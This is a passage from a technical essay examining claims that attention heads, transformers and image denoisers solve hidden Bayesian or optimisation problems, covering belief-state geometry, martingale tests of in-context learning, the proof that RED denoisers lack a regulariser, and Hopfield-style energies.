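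Without the Gaussian assumption, the Bayesian reading is trivial because it fits any rule that turns queries into positive weights. Multiplying those weights by any probability distribution over queries gives a joint distribution of queries and sources, under which the weights are exact posterior probabilities. Chedid also describes a simpler version that skips Bayes' rule and defines the probability of each source as its attention weight, which makes the output a conditional mean by definition. Both versions apply to an untrained head.

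### Squared error and log loss

The posterior mean is the estimate of the payload that minimises expected squared error, just as the mean of a list minimises the sum of squared distances to its entries.

The training objective, log loss on the next token, contains neither a payload nor a squared distance. The payload is not recorded anywhere, so measuring the squared error requires first deciding what Y stands for.

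A head's output can be the optimal estimate of the payload and still be insufficient for prediction. Suppose the payload is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one context, and always 0 in another. The posterior mean, which minimises expected squared error, is 0 in both. Suppose also that the next token is A when the payload is +1, B when it is −1 and C when it is 0. A predictor that knew the context would give A and B probability ½ each in the first context, and C probability 1 in the second. A predictor that received only the mean would have to make the same forecast in both. If the contexts are equally common, its best forecast is ¼ for A, ¼ for B and ½ for C, which raises the expected log loss in each context by log 2, or 0.69 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms).

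Chedid makes the general point with a decomposition that he credits to Silva and colleagues (2024). Let S be the representation that reaches the prediction head, the final part of the network that produces probabilities (it is not an attention head). Write p* for the true next-token probabilities given the whole context, p^S for the best prediction possible from S alone, and p̂ for the actual prediction. Then

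E KL(p*‖p̂) = I(next token; context | S) + E KL(p^S‖p̂)

Here E is the average over contexts, so the left side is the average excess log loss. The first term on the right is the information about the next token that S has lost, and the second is the prediction head's error in using what remains. In Chedid's example, two equally common contexts produce the same S, but the probabilities of the two possible next tokens are 0.9 and 0.1 in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The best prediction from S is 0.5 for each token, which gives an excess loss of 0.368 nats. If the prediction head instead outputs 0.6 and 0.4, the excess loss rises by 0.020 nats, and better training of the head could remove only this increase.

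In the example with payloads of +1, −1 and 0, all 0.69 nats are lost information. Value vectors of (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0) would preserve this information, because the two means would be (0, 1) and (0, 0), which a later layer could tell apart. Gradient descent adjusts the value matrix to reduce log loss, which favours values of this kind. A real network also has other heads and carries each token's own vector forward alongside their outputs, so information lost in one head's average may survive elsewhere.

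The two optima coincide in one special case, where each value vector lists the next-token probabilities that would be correct if its token were the source, and the weights are the correct posterior probabilities. The payload is then the next token itself. With values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), which is the correct prediction. Chedid concedes that his assumptions need not describe trained heads, and that numerical weights and predictive behaviour cannot uniquely determine what a learned representation does.

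### A Bayesian network built from the weights

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes a much stronger claim about whole transformers. A Bayesian network represents uncertain variables as the nodes of a graph and their probabilistic dependences as its links. Belief propagation is an algorithm that estimates the probability of each variable by repeatedly combining its neighbours' current beliefs. In Coppola's version, a yes-or-no variable whose two neighbours hold beliefs m₀ and m₁ gets the new belief

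m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, combine to give 0.73. The same result comes from adding the log-odds of the two beliefs and applying the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds back to probabilities.

Coppola proves that each layer of a "sigmoid transformer", whatever its weights, performs one round of weighted belief propagation on an "implicit factor graph". The proof, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, builds this graph from the network. Token positions become nodes, attention weights become links, and the weights of the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, become the rules for combining beliefs. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" but argues that the identification is still informative. However, a graph defined to match the computation will also match it in a network with random weights. The graph's links change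 with every input because the attention weights do, whereas a Bayesian network normally stays fixed while the evidence varies. The theorem's update rule also takes the log-odds of the incoming beliefs before weighting them, which an ordinary feed-forward layer does not do.

In another, more substantial theorem, Coppola gives explicit weights that carry out exact belief propagation on any graph with pairwise links. Each token consists of eight numbers, including its current belief, its own index and a neighbour's index, and the attention heads use the indices to look up the neighbours' beliefs. On graphs without loops, enough passes give the exact posterior probabilities. This shows what the architecture can do when someone chooses the weights and supplies the graph as input, but it isn't evidence that training on text produces such weights.

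The paper's evidence from training is a small experiment. A transformer with about 5,000 parameters was trained on 18,000 random two-variable graphs, and its mean absolute error on 2,000 others was only 0.00075. However, the training objective was the squared error between the network's outputs and the exact posteriors, so the network was trained explicitly to solve the Bayesian problem. The network also used the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) instead of the sigmoid, and Coppola acknowledges that its internal quantities therefore need not correspond to those in the proof.

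### Beliefs derived from the training data

Chedid assumes a probabilistic model, and Coppola builds one from the network. A third approach starts from the training data. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If researchers generate the data themselves, they can work out those probabilities and what a predictor has to keep track of to compute them. The loss and the data together can then imply a Bayesian problem that does not appear in the loss formula.

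Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between unseen states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer holds a belief η, a list of probabilities for the current state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. On seeing x, the observer updates η to

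η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the process's next token. At each position, every layer of the transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The researchers recorded this vector and used linear regression to predict the ideal belief from its 64 numbers. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

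A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern by chance, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, the fractal also appeared in the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the match.

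The ideal beliefs for Mess3 have nearly the same geometry as its next-token probabilities, so the network might have represented only the probabilities, which it was trained to predict. A second process distinguishes the two possibilities by emitting two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. After seeing the first random bit, an observer expects either value next with equal probability, but must remember the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, so the regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together.

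These results show that a linear map can extract the beliefs from the network. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them to carry out Bayesian updates. They also cite a network with hand-picked weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require the linear form that gradient descent found.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at how attention builds the beliefs. Exact updating goes through the tokens one at a time, while attention adds up contributions from all of them at once. The researchers therefore derived a version of the update that attention could perform:

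belief = base rate + Σₛ [P(current state | token at position s) − base rate]

The additive formula treats each token as if it were the only evidence. In Mess3, it multiplies the effect of a token n steps back by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving from one state to a given other state. In one of the settings studied, x was 0.15 and each state produced its favoured token with probability 0.6. A run of identical tokens moves the exact belief in the state that favours that token from 0.33 to 0.60, then 0.73, and eventually to a ceiling of 0.82. The additive formula gives 0.60, then 0.75, and a ceiling of 0.93, because it counts each token's evidence separately.

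This account makes predictions that the softmax formula does not. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers across a range of settings and found that attention decayed with distance at the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. When x exceeds 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail, and it did. Two heads solved the problem by supplying the positive and negative contributions. The feed-forward layer then turned the additive beliefs into nearly exact ones, though how it does this has not been characterised.

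The vectors entering the head at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction, and the researchers do not know why. The match also worsened gradually when the probability of a state's favoured token fell outside the range 0.2 to 0.6.

The learned solution is quite different from Chedid's model of a head. The attention weights barely depended on which tokens were present, so it would be strange to read them as evidence about which token is the hidden source. They measure how much old evidence still counts, while the value vectors carry each token's information about the hidden state. The weights can still be called posterior probabilities, as any positive weights can, but that description would miss what this network learned.

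Other small-scale work measures how closely a network's predictions match the ideal. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal (2025) reports that small transformers reproduced exact posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits on tasks designed to make memorisation impossible. Feed-forward networks of matched capacity did worse by orders of magnitude. All these experiments depend on knowing the process that generated the data. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and they note that for natural language the ideal beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream.

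### The martingale test and its successors

The process that generates the training text of large language models is unknown, so researchers have tested these models for consistency instead. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Several earlier papers had proposed that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference about the task.

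Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of that proposal. Suppose the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian's forecast for the next example must then equal the forecast for any later one, averaged over what might happen in between. This is the martingale property, and a model violates it if its forecasts shift, on average, when its own predictions are added to the examples. For example, someone who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and sees one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If that toss is a head, the forecast rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, the forecast falls to 1/2. The average, 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, is still 2/3.

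Falck and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4, a series of numbers, let them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed the tests when the continuations were 25 tosses long, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the continuations were 100 tosses long. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

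This evidence against exact Bayesian inference in those models holds up, but it is weaker against approximate inference. Falck and colleagues observed that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance over a long continuation, so they gave more weight to short continuations. The models they tested are also several generations old.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact equivalence fails and ask how much this increases log loss. They prove that the average excess loss over different orderings of the same examples is the sum of the excess loss of the order-averaged prediction and a non-negative term due to sensitivity to order. With 256 examples in the prompt, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were within 0.011 to 0.039 bits of the Bayesian ones, after the researchers mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution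 to prevent extreme losses.

That is a small amount, but with 256 examples almost any sensible rule would come close. If 100 of 256 binary symbols are ones, the Bayesian rule and the plain frequency both give a probability of 0.391 that the next symbol is a one. The comparison is more informative with few examples, where the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the plain frequency. However, the plain frequency is a weak baseline because it gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Adding one to each count fixes this, but the resulting rule is the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

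A newer version of the martingale test uses ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers sampled separately from the model largely removed the drift.

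Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Even the full property would be modest evidence of good inference. A model that chose its first answer at random and always repeated it would satisfy the property exactly, because its later probabilities, averaged over the possible first answers, would equal its initial ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drift stops because the model conditions on its own recent answers, so some of the stability may come from copying.

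## Image denoisers and the proof that no regulariser exists

Some claims that a component solves an optimisation problem can be proved false. In 2016 three researchers published a family of algorithms for repairing images, along with an objective they were meant to minimise. Two years later, two other researchers proved that no objective of the required kind exists for many popular denoisers. The algorithms still work well, so it is unclear what they are doing if not minimising such an objective.

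### Building a regulariser from a denoiser

Suppose a camera records y = Ax + e, where x is the true image (a long list of pixel values), the matrix A describes the blur, and e is random noise. Many different images would explain the same recording almost equally well. Programs that recover x therefore often minimise

ℓ(x; y) + λρ(x)

The first term measures the mismatch with the recording, and for Gaussian noise of variance σ² it is ‖Ax − y‖²/2σ². The regulariser ρ penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. Choosing ρ is the hard part, because nobody has a formula for what natural images look like.

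Engineers had very good denoisers, functions f that take a noisy image and return a cleaner one. An earlier method, plug-and-play, used a denoiser in place of the step that handles the regulariser in a standard optimisation algorithm. This often gave good images, but it was unclear what objective, if any, the altered algorithm minimised.

Romano, Elad and Milanfar (2016), in *The Little Engine that Could*, proposed to remove the doubt by writing down a regulariser in terms of the denoiser:

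ρ(x) = ½ x·(x − f(x))

The method is called regularisation by denoising, or RED. Its penalty is small if the denoiser leaves the image x almost unchanged, or if the part it removes is uncorrelated with x, as pure noise would be.

Their algorithms rely on the gradient of ρ being x − f(x), the part that the denoiser removes. Gradient descent then takes the form

x ← x − μ[Aᵀ(Ax − y)/σ² + λ(x − f(x))]

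where μ is the step size. Each step runs the denoiser once and never has to differentiate it.

To derive this gradient, Romano and colleagues imposed two conditions on f. The first was local homogeneity, meaning that making an image 1% brighter makes the output 1% brighter. The second was that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J could not exceed 1 in size. J is the table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output pixel i changes with input pixel j. From these conditions they concluded that ρ is convex and that, in most cases, the algorithms reach the global minimum of the whole objective. They also reported state-of-the-art results in removing blur and sharpening low-resolution images.

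### The proof

The product rule gives the gradient of ρ as

∇ρ(x) = x − ½f(x) − ½Jᵀx

Local homogeneity implies that Jx = f(x), but the formula contains the transpose, Jᵀx. Romano and colleagues had written J instead of Jᵀ. In *Regularization by Denoising*, Reehorst and Schniter (2018) pointed out that the gradient simplifies to x − f(x) only if J is also symmetric, meaning that output i responds to input j exactly as output j responds to input i.

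Perhaps a different regulariser would have the right gradient. Reehorst and Schniter proved that none does if J is not symmetric. Suppose that some ρ has gradient x − f(x), and let r(x) = ½‖x‖² − ρ(x). The gradient of r is then f(x), so each output fᵢ is the derivative of r with respect to xᵢ. Differentiating again gives

∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂²r/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ = ∂²r/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The Jacobian must therefore be symmetric everywhere, and asymmetry at a single image is enough to rule out every possible ρ.

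A filter for images of two pixels shows what goes wrong:

f(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, 0.5x₂)

The second pixel affects the first output, but the first pixel does not affect the second output. If f were the gradient of some function r, integrating f along a path would give the change in r, so the integral around any closed path would be zero. Anticlockwise from the origin, the four sides of the unit square contribute 0.25, 0.25, −0.45 and −0.25. The total is −0.2, so no such r exists. Yet this filter satisfies both of the original conditions, since it is linear, and therefore exactly homogeneous, and both eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 0.5.

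The same filter shows that the algorithm can miss the minimum of the RED objective. Suppose there is no blur, the recorded pixels are (1, 1), and σ² and λ are both 1. The objective has its lowest value, 0.286, at (0.714, 0.714). The algorithm settles at (0.756, 0.667), where the objective is 0.289. If it started at the minimum, it would move away and increase the objective.

Softmax passes this test because its derivatives, aₖ(δₖⱼ − aⱼ)/τ, stay the same when k and j swap places. The entropy problem depends on this symmetry because the attention weights are the gradient of its maximum value, V(s). If the derivatives were asymmetric, no penalty Ω could produce the weights.

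### How asymmetric real denoisers are

Reehorst and Schniter estimated the Jacobians of six denoisers on 17 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, taken from standard test photographs. They raised and lowered each input pixel by 0.001 and recorded the change in every output pixel. Their measure of asymmetry was

‖J − Jᵀ‖² / ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for a symmetric Jacobian and can be at most 4. The two-pixel filter scores 0.15.

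They also computed the true gradient of the RED regulariser numerically and compared it with two formulas. The first, x − f(x), requires both homogeneity and symmetry, while the second requires only homogeneity. The errors below are squared errors divided by the squared size of the true gradient.

| Denoiser | Asymmetry | Error of x − f(x) | Error assuming only homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 0.000 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
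| Median filter | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| TNRD | 0.038 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DnCNN | 0.017 | 1.76 | 1.69 |

The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it, so each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel. Its Jacobian is symmetric only if, whenever pixel i takes its value from pixel j, pixel j also takes its value from pixel i. A score of 1.50 implies that this held for only about a quarter of the pixels.

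Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of others, giving more weight to pixels with similar surroundings. The weights are a softmax of negative squared distances between patches. Similarity is mutual, but the division that makes each pixel's weights sum to one is not. A pixel in a plain sky has many close matches and gives each a small weight, while a pixel in an unusual spot may have only a few and give each a large one. (Softmax itself is still symmetric as a function of its scores. The asymmetry here is between pixels.)

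BM3D stacks similar patches and filters them together. TNRD and DnCNN are trained neural networks, and they were much less asymmetric than the other three. Reehorst and Schniter describe every denoiser except wavelet thresholding as far from symmetric, which seems too strong for DnCNN. The antisymmetric part of its Jacobian accounts for only about 0.4% of the Jacobian's total squared size. DnCNN still had the largest gradient error, and the last column shows that nearly all of it came from a failure of homogeneity.

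Romano and colleagues tested homogeneity by comparing f(1.01x) with 1.01f(x) and found them almost equal. This is a weak test, because both quantities are close to f(x) for any smooth filter. The gradient depends on the difference between them divided by 0.01, which can be large even when the difference is small.

The prediction from the two-pixel example also held for real images. Reehorst and Schniter ran RED's gradient descent with the median filter on a noisy photograph of a starfish. The algorithm approached a point where its updates were zero, as intended, but the RED objective did not fall as it ran. For all six denoisers, plots showed that the objective had lower values near the point where the algorithm settled.

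None of this made the recovered images worse. Reehorst and Schniter accept that the algorithms "work very well in practice", and they designed faster ones using only the condition that the updates must vanish. With TNRD as the denoiser, one of these took 15 steps to reach a given quality on a blurred image, compared with about 50 for the original methods. They also proved, without needing a regulariser, that one of their methods converges if the mismatch term is convex, the updates vanish somewhere, and the denoiser never increases the distance between two images. But without a regulariser, a program can't check its progress by computing the objective, as many optimisation programs do when choosing a step size.

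### Score matching by denoising

Reehorst and Schniter's replacement explanation starts from the best possible denoiser. Suppose that clean images x have probability density p and that the noise is Gaussian with variance ν. The density of noisy images r is then a blurred version of p:

p_ν(r) = ∫ p(x) N(r; x, νI) dx

where N(r; x, νI) is the Gaussian density centred on x. Differentiating this Gaussian with respect to r multiplies it by (x − r)/ν. Dividing the result by p_ν(r) turns the integral into an average over the clean images that could have produced r:

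∇ log p_ν(r) = (E[x | r] − r)/ν

This is Tweedie's formula. The left side, the gradient of a log density, is called the score, and E[x | r] on the right is the posterior mean of the clean image. If f is exactly the posterior mean, then r − f(r) is the gradient of −ν log p_ν(r). An exact posterior-mean denoiser therefore does have a regulariser with the gradient that RED needs, although it is generally not the one Romano and colleagues proposed.

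Its Jacobian must then be symmetric. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, gives the Jacobian as the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. Covariance matrices are symmetric because the covariance of pixels i and j does not depend on which comes first.

Engineers commonly train denoising networks by adding noise to clean images and minimising the squared error of the network's output. The expected squared error of any denoiser f equals that of the posterior mean f* plus the average of ‖f(r) − f*(r)‖². Training therefore moves f towards f*, and (f(r) − r)/ν towards the score. Reehorst and Schniter call this account score matching by denoising. In this account, RED algorithms look for an image where the gradient of the mismatch balances the estimated score. This is approximately the condition for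 the most probable image when p_ν is the prior.

The approximation can be good without having a symmetric Jacobian. Training rewards accurate outputs, and a function with small errors can have large errors in its derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x₂) to the first output of a denoiser with a symmetric Jacobian changes that output by at most 0.01 but changes the (1,2) entry of the Jacobian by as much as 1.

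Unlike the entropy reading of softmax, this reading depends on training. The training objective is squared error on noisy images, and the unstated problem involves the density of those images, which does not appear in the loss. There is no reason to expect a network with random parameters to approximate the score of natural images. We would expect the low asymmetry of TNRD and DnCNN if training had brought them close to posterior means. However, Reehorst and Schniter did not test untrained versions of the two networks, so some of the symmetry might come from the architecture.

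The explanation is weaker for hand-designed filters. Any function can be called an approximation to the posterior mean, so the description is useful only if the error is small. The median filter has an asymmetry of 1.50, so its derivatives are very unlike those of any posterior mean, and it isn't obvious why the filter should be a good guide to the score.

The account also implies a particular weight for the regulariser, λ = 1/ν. In the deblurring test with TNRD, ν was about 10.6, which would make λ about 0.095. Reehorst and Schniter instead used 0.02, following the recommendations of Romano and colleagues, so the test did not check this prediction.

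### A correct objective that invites a wrong reading

The posterior mean has a second optimality reading, and this one is also exact. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, considered images with added white Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. For any prior distribution of clean images, the posterior mean is the x that minimises

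½‖y − x‖² + φ(x)

for some penalty φ. Here the denoiser's output minimises the whole objective, whereas in RED the part that the denoiser removes is supposed to be the gradient of the regulariser.

This objective has the same form as the one for the most probable clean image, often called the MAP estimate. In the MAP objective, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior multiplied by the noise variance, so a lower penalty means a more likely image. The penalty for the posterior mean can be read this way only if the prior is Gaussian.

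Liu uses an example simple enough to check by hand. A signal is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has variance t. The posterior mean is tanh(y/t), which for y = 1 and t = 2 is 0.46. It minimises (z − y)²/2t + R(z), with

R(z) = ½[(1 + z) log(1 + z) + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] − z²/2t

for z between −1 and 1. When t = 2, this penalty is 0 at z = 0 and rises to 0.44 at −1 and 1. Someone who read it as a negative log prior would conclude that 0 is the most likely signal and that −1 and 1 are the least likely in the range. In fact the signal is always −1 or 1 and never 0. The penalty is low near 0 because an uncertain estimate should lie between the two possibilities.

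Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, call this mistake a "reverse reading" and give a more practical example. Engineers often penalise the sum of the absolute values of a signal's entries because this produces estimates with many zeros. The estimate is the MAP estimate if the entries follow a Laplacian distribution, so people often suppose that anyone who uses the penalty believes in that distribution. But typical Laplacian signals are not close to having many zeros, and when they are recovered from a small number of nearly noiseless measurements, the absolute-value penalty can do worse than a squared one. The absolute-value penalty works better for signals with a few very large entries, for which its estimate approximates the posterior mean.

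Liu also proves that the penalty for the posterior mean usually has to change with the noise level, although a belief about which images are natural should not depend on how noisy the camera is. If the possible signals are bounded, as pixel values are, and there is more than one of them, no single penalty gives the exact posterior mean at two different noise variances. The posterior mean determines the penalty up to a constant, but in the example the penalties for variances 2 and 3 differ by z²/12, which is not constant.

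In practice, using the wrong penalty may increase the error only slightly. For the two-valued signal, whose own variance is 1, using the penalty for variance 2 when the noise has variance 3 raised the mean squared error by 0.0026. The reverse substitution raised it by 0.0020. A compromise penalty raised it by about 0.0006 at both noise levels.

With other kinds of noise, the objective may not exist. Gribonval and Nikolova show that if noise is added to two or more pixels, only white Gaussian noise guarantees a penalty of this form for every prior. In *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, Gribonval and Machart (2013) had already extended the original result to blurred images and to Gaussian noise correlated between pixels, though with correlated noise the mismatch term has to be weighted to suit the noise. With Laplacian noise, the posterior mean for some priors solves no penalised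 least-squares problem, even though it still minimises expected squared error.

### What the theorem leaves open

Reehorst and Schniter's theorem rules out a regulariser whose gradient is exactly x − f(x), but other quantities can still fall as the algorithm runs. In the two-pixel example, the distance to the algorithm's resting point shrinks at every step if the steps are small enough. But calculating this distance requires knowing the resting point in advance, so the distance explains the result no better than the trivial objectives that exist for every function.

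It may be more useful to look for a regulariser whose gradient is only close to x − f(x). The theorem rules out an exact regulariser for both DnCNN and the median filter, although DnCNN's Jacobian is nearly symmetric and the median filter's is not. For the two-pixel filter, averaging the Jacobian with its transpose gives a regulariser that changes each recovered pixel by less than 0.05. For a real denoiser, someone would have to measure how much such a replacement changes the final image. Reehorst and Schniter compared the algorithms only with the original RED objective, so their results do not show whether a better approximate objective exists.

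Recent work mostly accepts the theorem but still uses the regulariser. In *Regularization by denoising*, Faye, Fall and Dobigeon (2024) turn the regulariser into a probability distribution over images, with Jacobian symmetry among their conditions. They note that many popular denoisers lack this symmetry, but that RED performs very well even when the conditions hold only partially. In *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, Tan, Mukherjee and Tang (2025) still list the regularisers implied by modern denoisers as an open theoretical problem.

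Bajpai, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Denoiser Driven Iterative Regularization*, write that interpreting RED as minimising an objective is "not valid in general". They then assume a symmetric Jacobian for their own method, though they say their main results would be essentially unchanged without this assumption. They test the method with three denoisers, including the median filter and TNRD.

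Their other assumptions are harder to accept. They require the denoiser to bring any two images closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so it can leave only one image unchanged. They also require it to leave the true image unchanged and to be locally homogeneous, so it must leave a slightly brighter copy of that image unchanged too. All three requirements can hold only if the true image is completely black. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't explain the good experimental results.

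Another response is to build denoisers that satisfy the symmetry condition. One way is to train a network g that outputs a single number and define the denoiser as

f(x) = x − ∇g(x)

The regulariser is then g itself, and the Jacobian is symmetric because it consists of second derivatives of g. Wavelet thresholding has a symmetric Jacobian for a different reason, which is that it applies a matrix W, shrinks each resulting number separately, and then applies the transpose of W. Reehorst and Schniter cite an earlier finding by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio that autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input, have no valid energy function if their encoder and decoder matrices are unrelated. The same difficulty affects transformer layers.

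Defining f as the gradient of a convex function is enough to make its output the exact solution of a penalised least-squares problem. Liu cites recent work by Zhenghan Fang and colleagues that takes this approach with "learned proximal networks". A proximal map is one that returns the solution of such a problem.

In principle, these designs need not make denoising less accurate, because the best denoiser for white Gaussian noise already satisfies both conditions. A network of limited size may still lose some accuracy, and computing ∇g takes more work than running g alone. The regulariser exists because of the design and would exist even if the parameters were random, just as softmax would still solve the entropy problem. Training determines which images it penalises least.

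Minimising an actual objective does not guarantee better images either. Reehorst and Schniter removed blur from the starfish photograph using wavelet thresholding, which has a symmetric Jacobian, so their algorithms did have an objective to minimise. All of them ended with nearly the same image quality, but it was more than 1 decibel worse than at around the twentieth step, before they had reached the minimum. That difference corresponds to a mean squared error at least a quarter higher.

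## Transformer layers as steps that lower an energy

RED was meant to make each pass through a denoiser move an image downhill on a known objective. Some researchers similarly read a transformer's layers as steps that lower an energy computed from the token vectors.

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, study this idea under the name "unfolded optimisation". It involves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to find token vectors Y that minimise an energy E(Y; W), where W stands for the network's parameters. Running the network takes a fixed number of steps towards that minimum. The outer problem is ordinary training, which adjusts W so that the resulting vectors give a low loss. Training therefore shapes the energy, although the energy never appears in the loss. (The reading of in-context learning as gradient descent is a different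 claim, about a loss on the examples in a prompt.)

### Retrieving a stored pattern

The best-known energy for attention comes from models of memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as low points of an energy, so that a damaged pattern rolls down to a stored one. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), by Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues, introduced a version for continuous vectors. For a query ξ and stored patterns k₁ to kₙ, the energy is, up to a constant,

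E(ξ) = −τ log Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·ξ / τ) + ½‖ξ‖²

The first term is minus the highest value of the entropy problem for the scores kⱼ·ξ. Its slope is therefore minus the softmax-weighted average of the patterns, and the gradient of the whole energy is ξ − Σⱼ aⱼkⱼ. A gradient step of size 1 replaces the query with that average:

ξ ← Σⱼ aⱼkⱼ

This update is the output of an attention head whose values equal its keys. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) describes it more exactly as single-head attention with every learned projection matrix set to the identity.

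The step lowers the energy unless the query is already at a fixed point. The first term is concave, so it lies below its tangent at the current query. Replacing it with the tangent gives an upper bound on the energy, and the new query minimises that bound. The energy falls by at least half the squared distance that the query moves. With stored patterns 2, 1 and 0, a query of 1 and a temperature of 1, the weights are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The query moves to 1.575 and the energy drops from −1.91 to −2.13. The next step takes the query to 1.77, and it eventually reaches about 1.82.

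Where the query ends up depends on where it starts. According to ml-jku's *hopfield layers*, the research group's own explanation of the paper, the update is guaranteed to converge to a local minimum. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) refers to "global minima", which is too strong. If the stored patterns are 4 and −3, a query that starts at −1 settles near −3, where the energy is about −4.5, even though the energy is lower near 4, at about −8.

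### When every token moves

In this account, the stored patterns stay fixed while the query changes, which suits a query attending to a fixed memory. In a transformer's self-attention, however, the tokens attend to one another, and each layer computes new keys from vectors that the previous layer has changed. Each application of attention can still lower the energy for one query, but the next layer has a different energy function.

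Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, designed a new network with a single energy for all the tokens at once. For one head, the attention part is

E = −τ Σ_c log Σ_{b≠c} exp(k_b·q_c / τ)

Each token appears in this sum as a query in its own term and as a key in the terms of the others, so the energy's gradient with respect to a token has two parts. One is ordinary attention with a particular choice of values. The other, which ordinary attention lacks, carries information to a token from the tokens that attend to it. Hoover and colleagues note that this extra part is crucial for repeated updates to minimise the energy, and that it doubles the arithmetic in the attention step.

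The missing part is a serious problem for language models. They hide later tokens from earlier ones (masking), so each token's update can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The two-pixel filter has the same asymmetry, and the theorem that ruled out a regulariser for it applies here too. Unless the tokens do not interact, no function of all the token vectors can have a masked attention layer's update as its gradient. Describing such a layer with an energy therefore requires either a separate energy for each token or steps that are not plain gradient steps.

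The Energy Transformer avoids the difficulty by not masking in this way. It applies one block repeatedly until the token vectors stop changing, and its design guarantees that the energy falls whatever parameters it learns. Hoover and colleagues trained it to fill in photographs with half of their patches hidden. It reproduced textures such as dog fur well but missed some larger structure, in one case failing to draw both of a dog's eyes. Early steps relied mostly on attention to bring in information from visible patches. Later steps relied on a second part of the energy, which stores typical patches, to sharpen the result.

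They also compared it with other methods at finding anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent reviewers, in four networks, training on either 1% or 40% of the nodes. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the rare anomalous class equal weight, the Energy Transformer came first in six of the eight comparisons and beat an ordinary graph transformer in all eight. On the largest network, with 1% of the nodes for training, it scored 79.1, against 75.9 for the best specialised method and 64.3 for the graph transformer. With 40%, the specialised method was slightly ahead, by 83.9 to 83.5. These results are good for a new design, but the model was built to have the property that ordinary transformers lack.

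### An energy for self-attention

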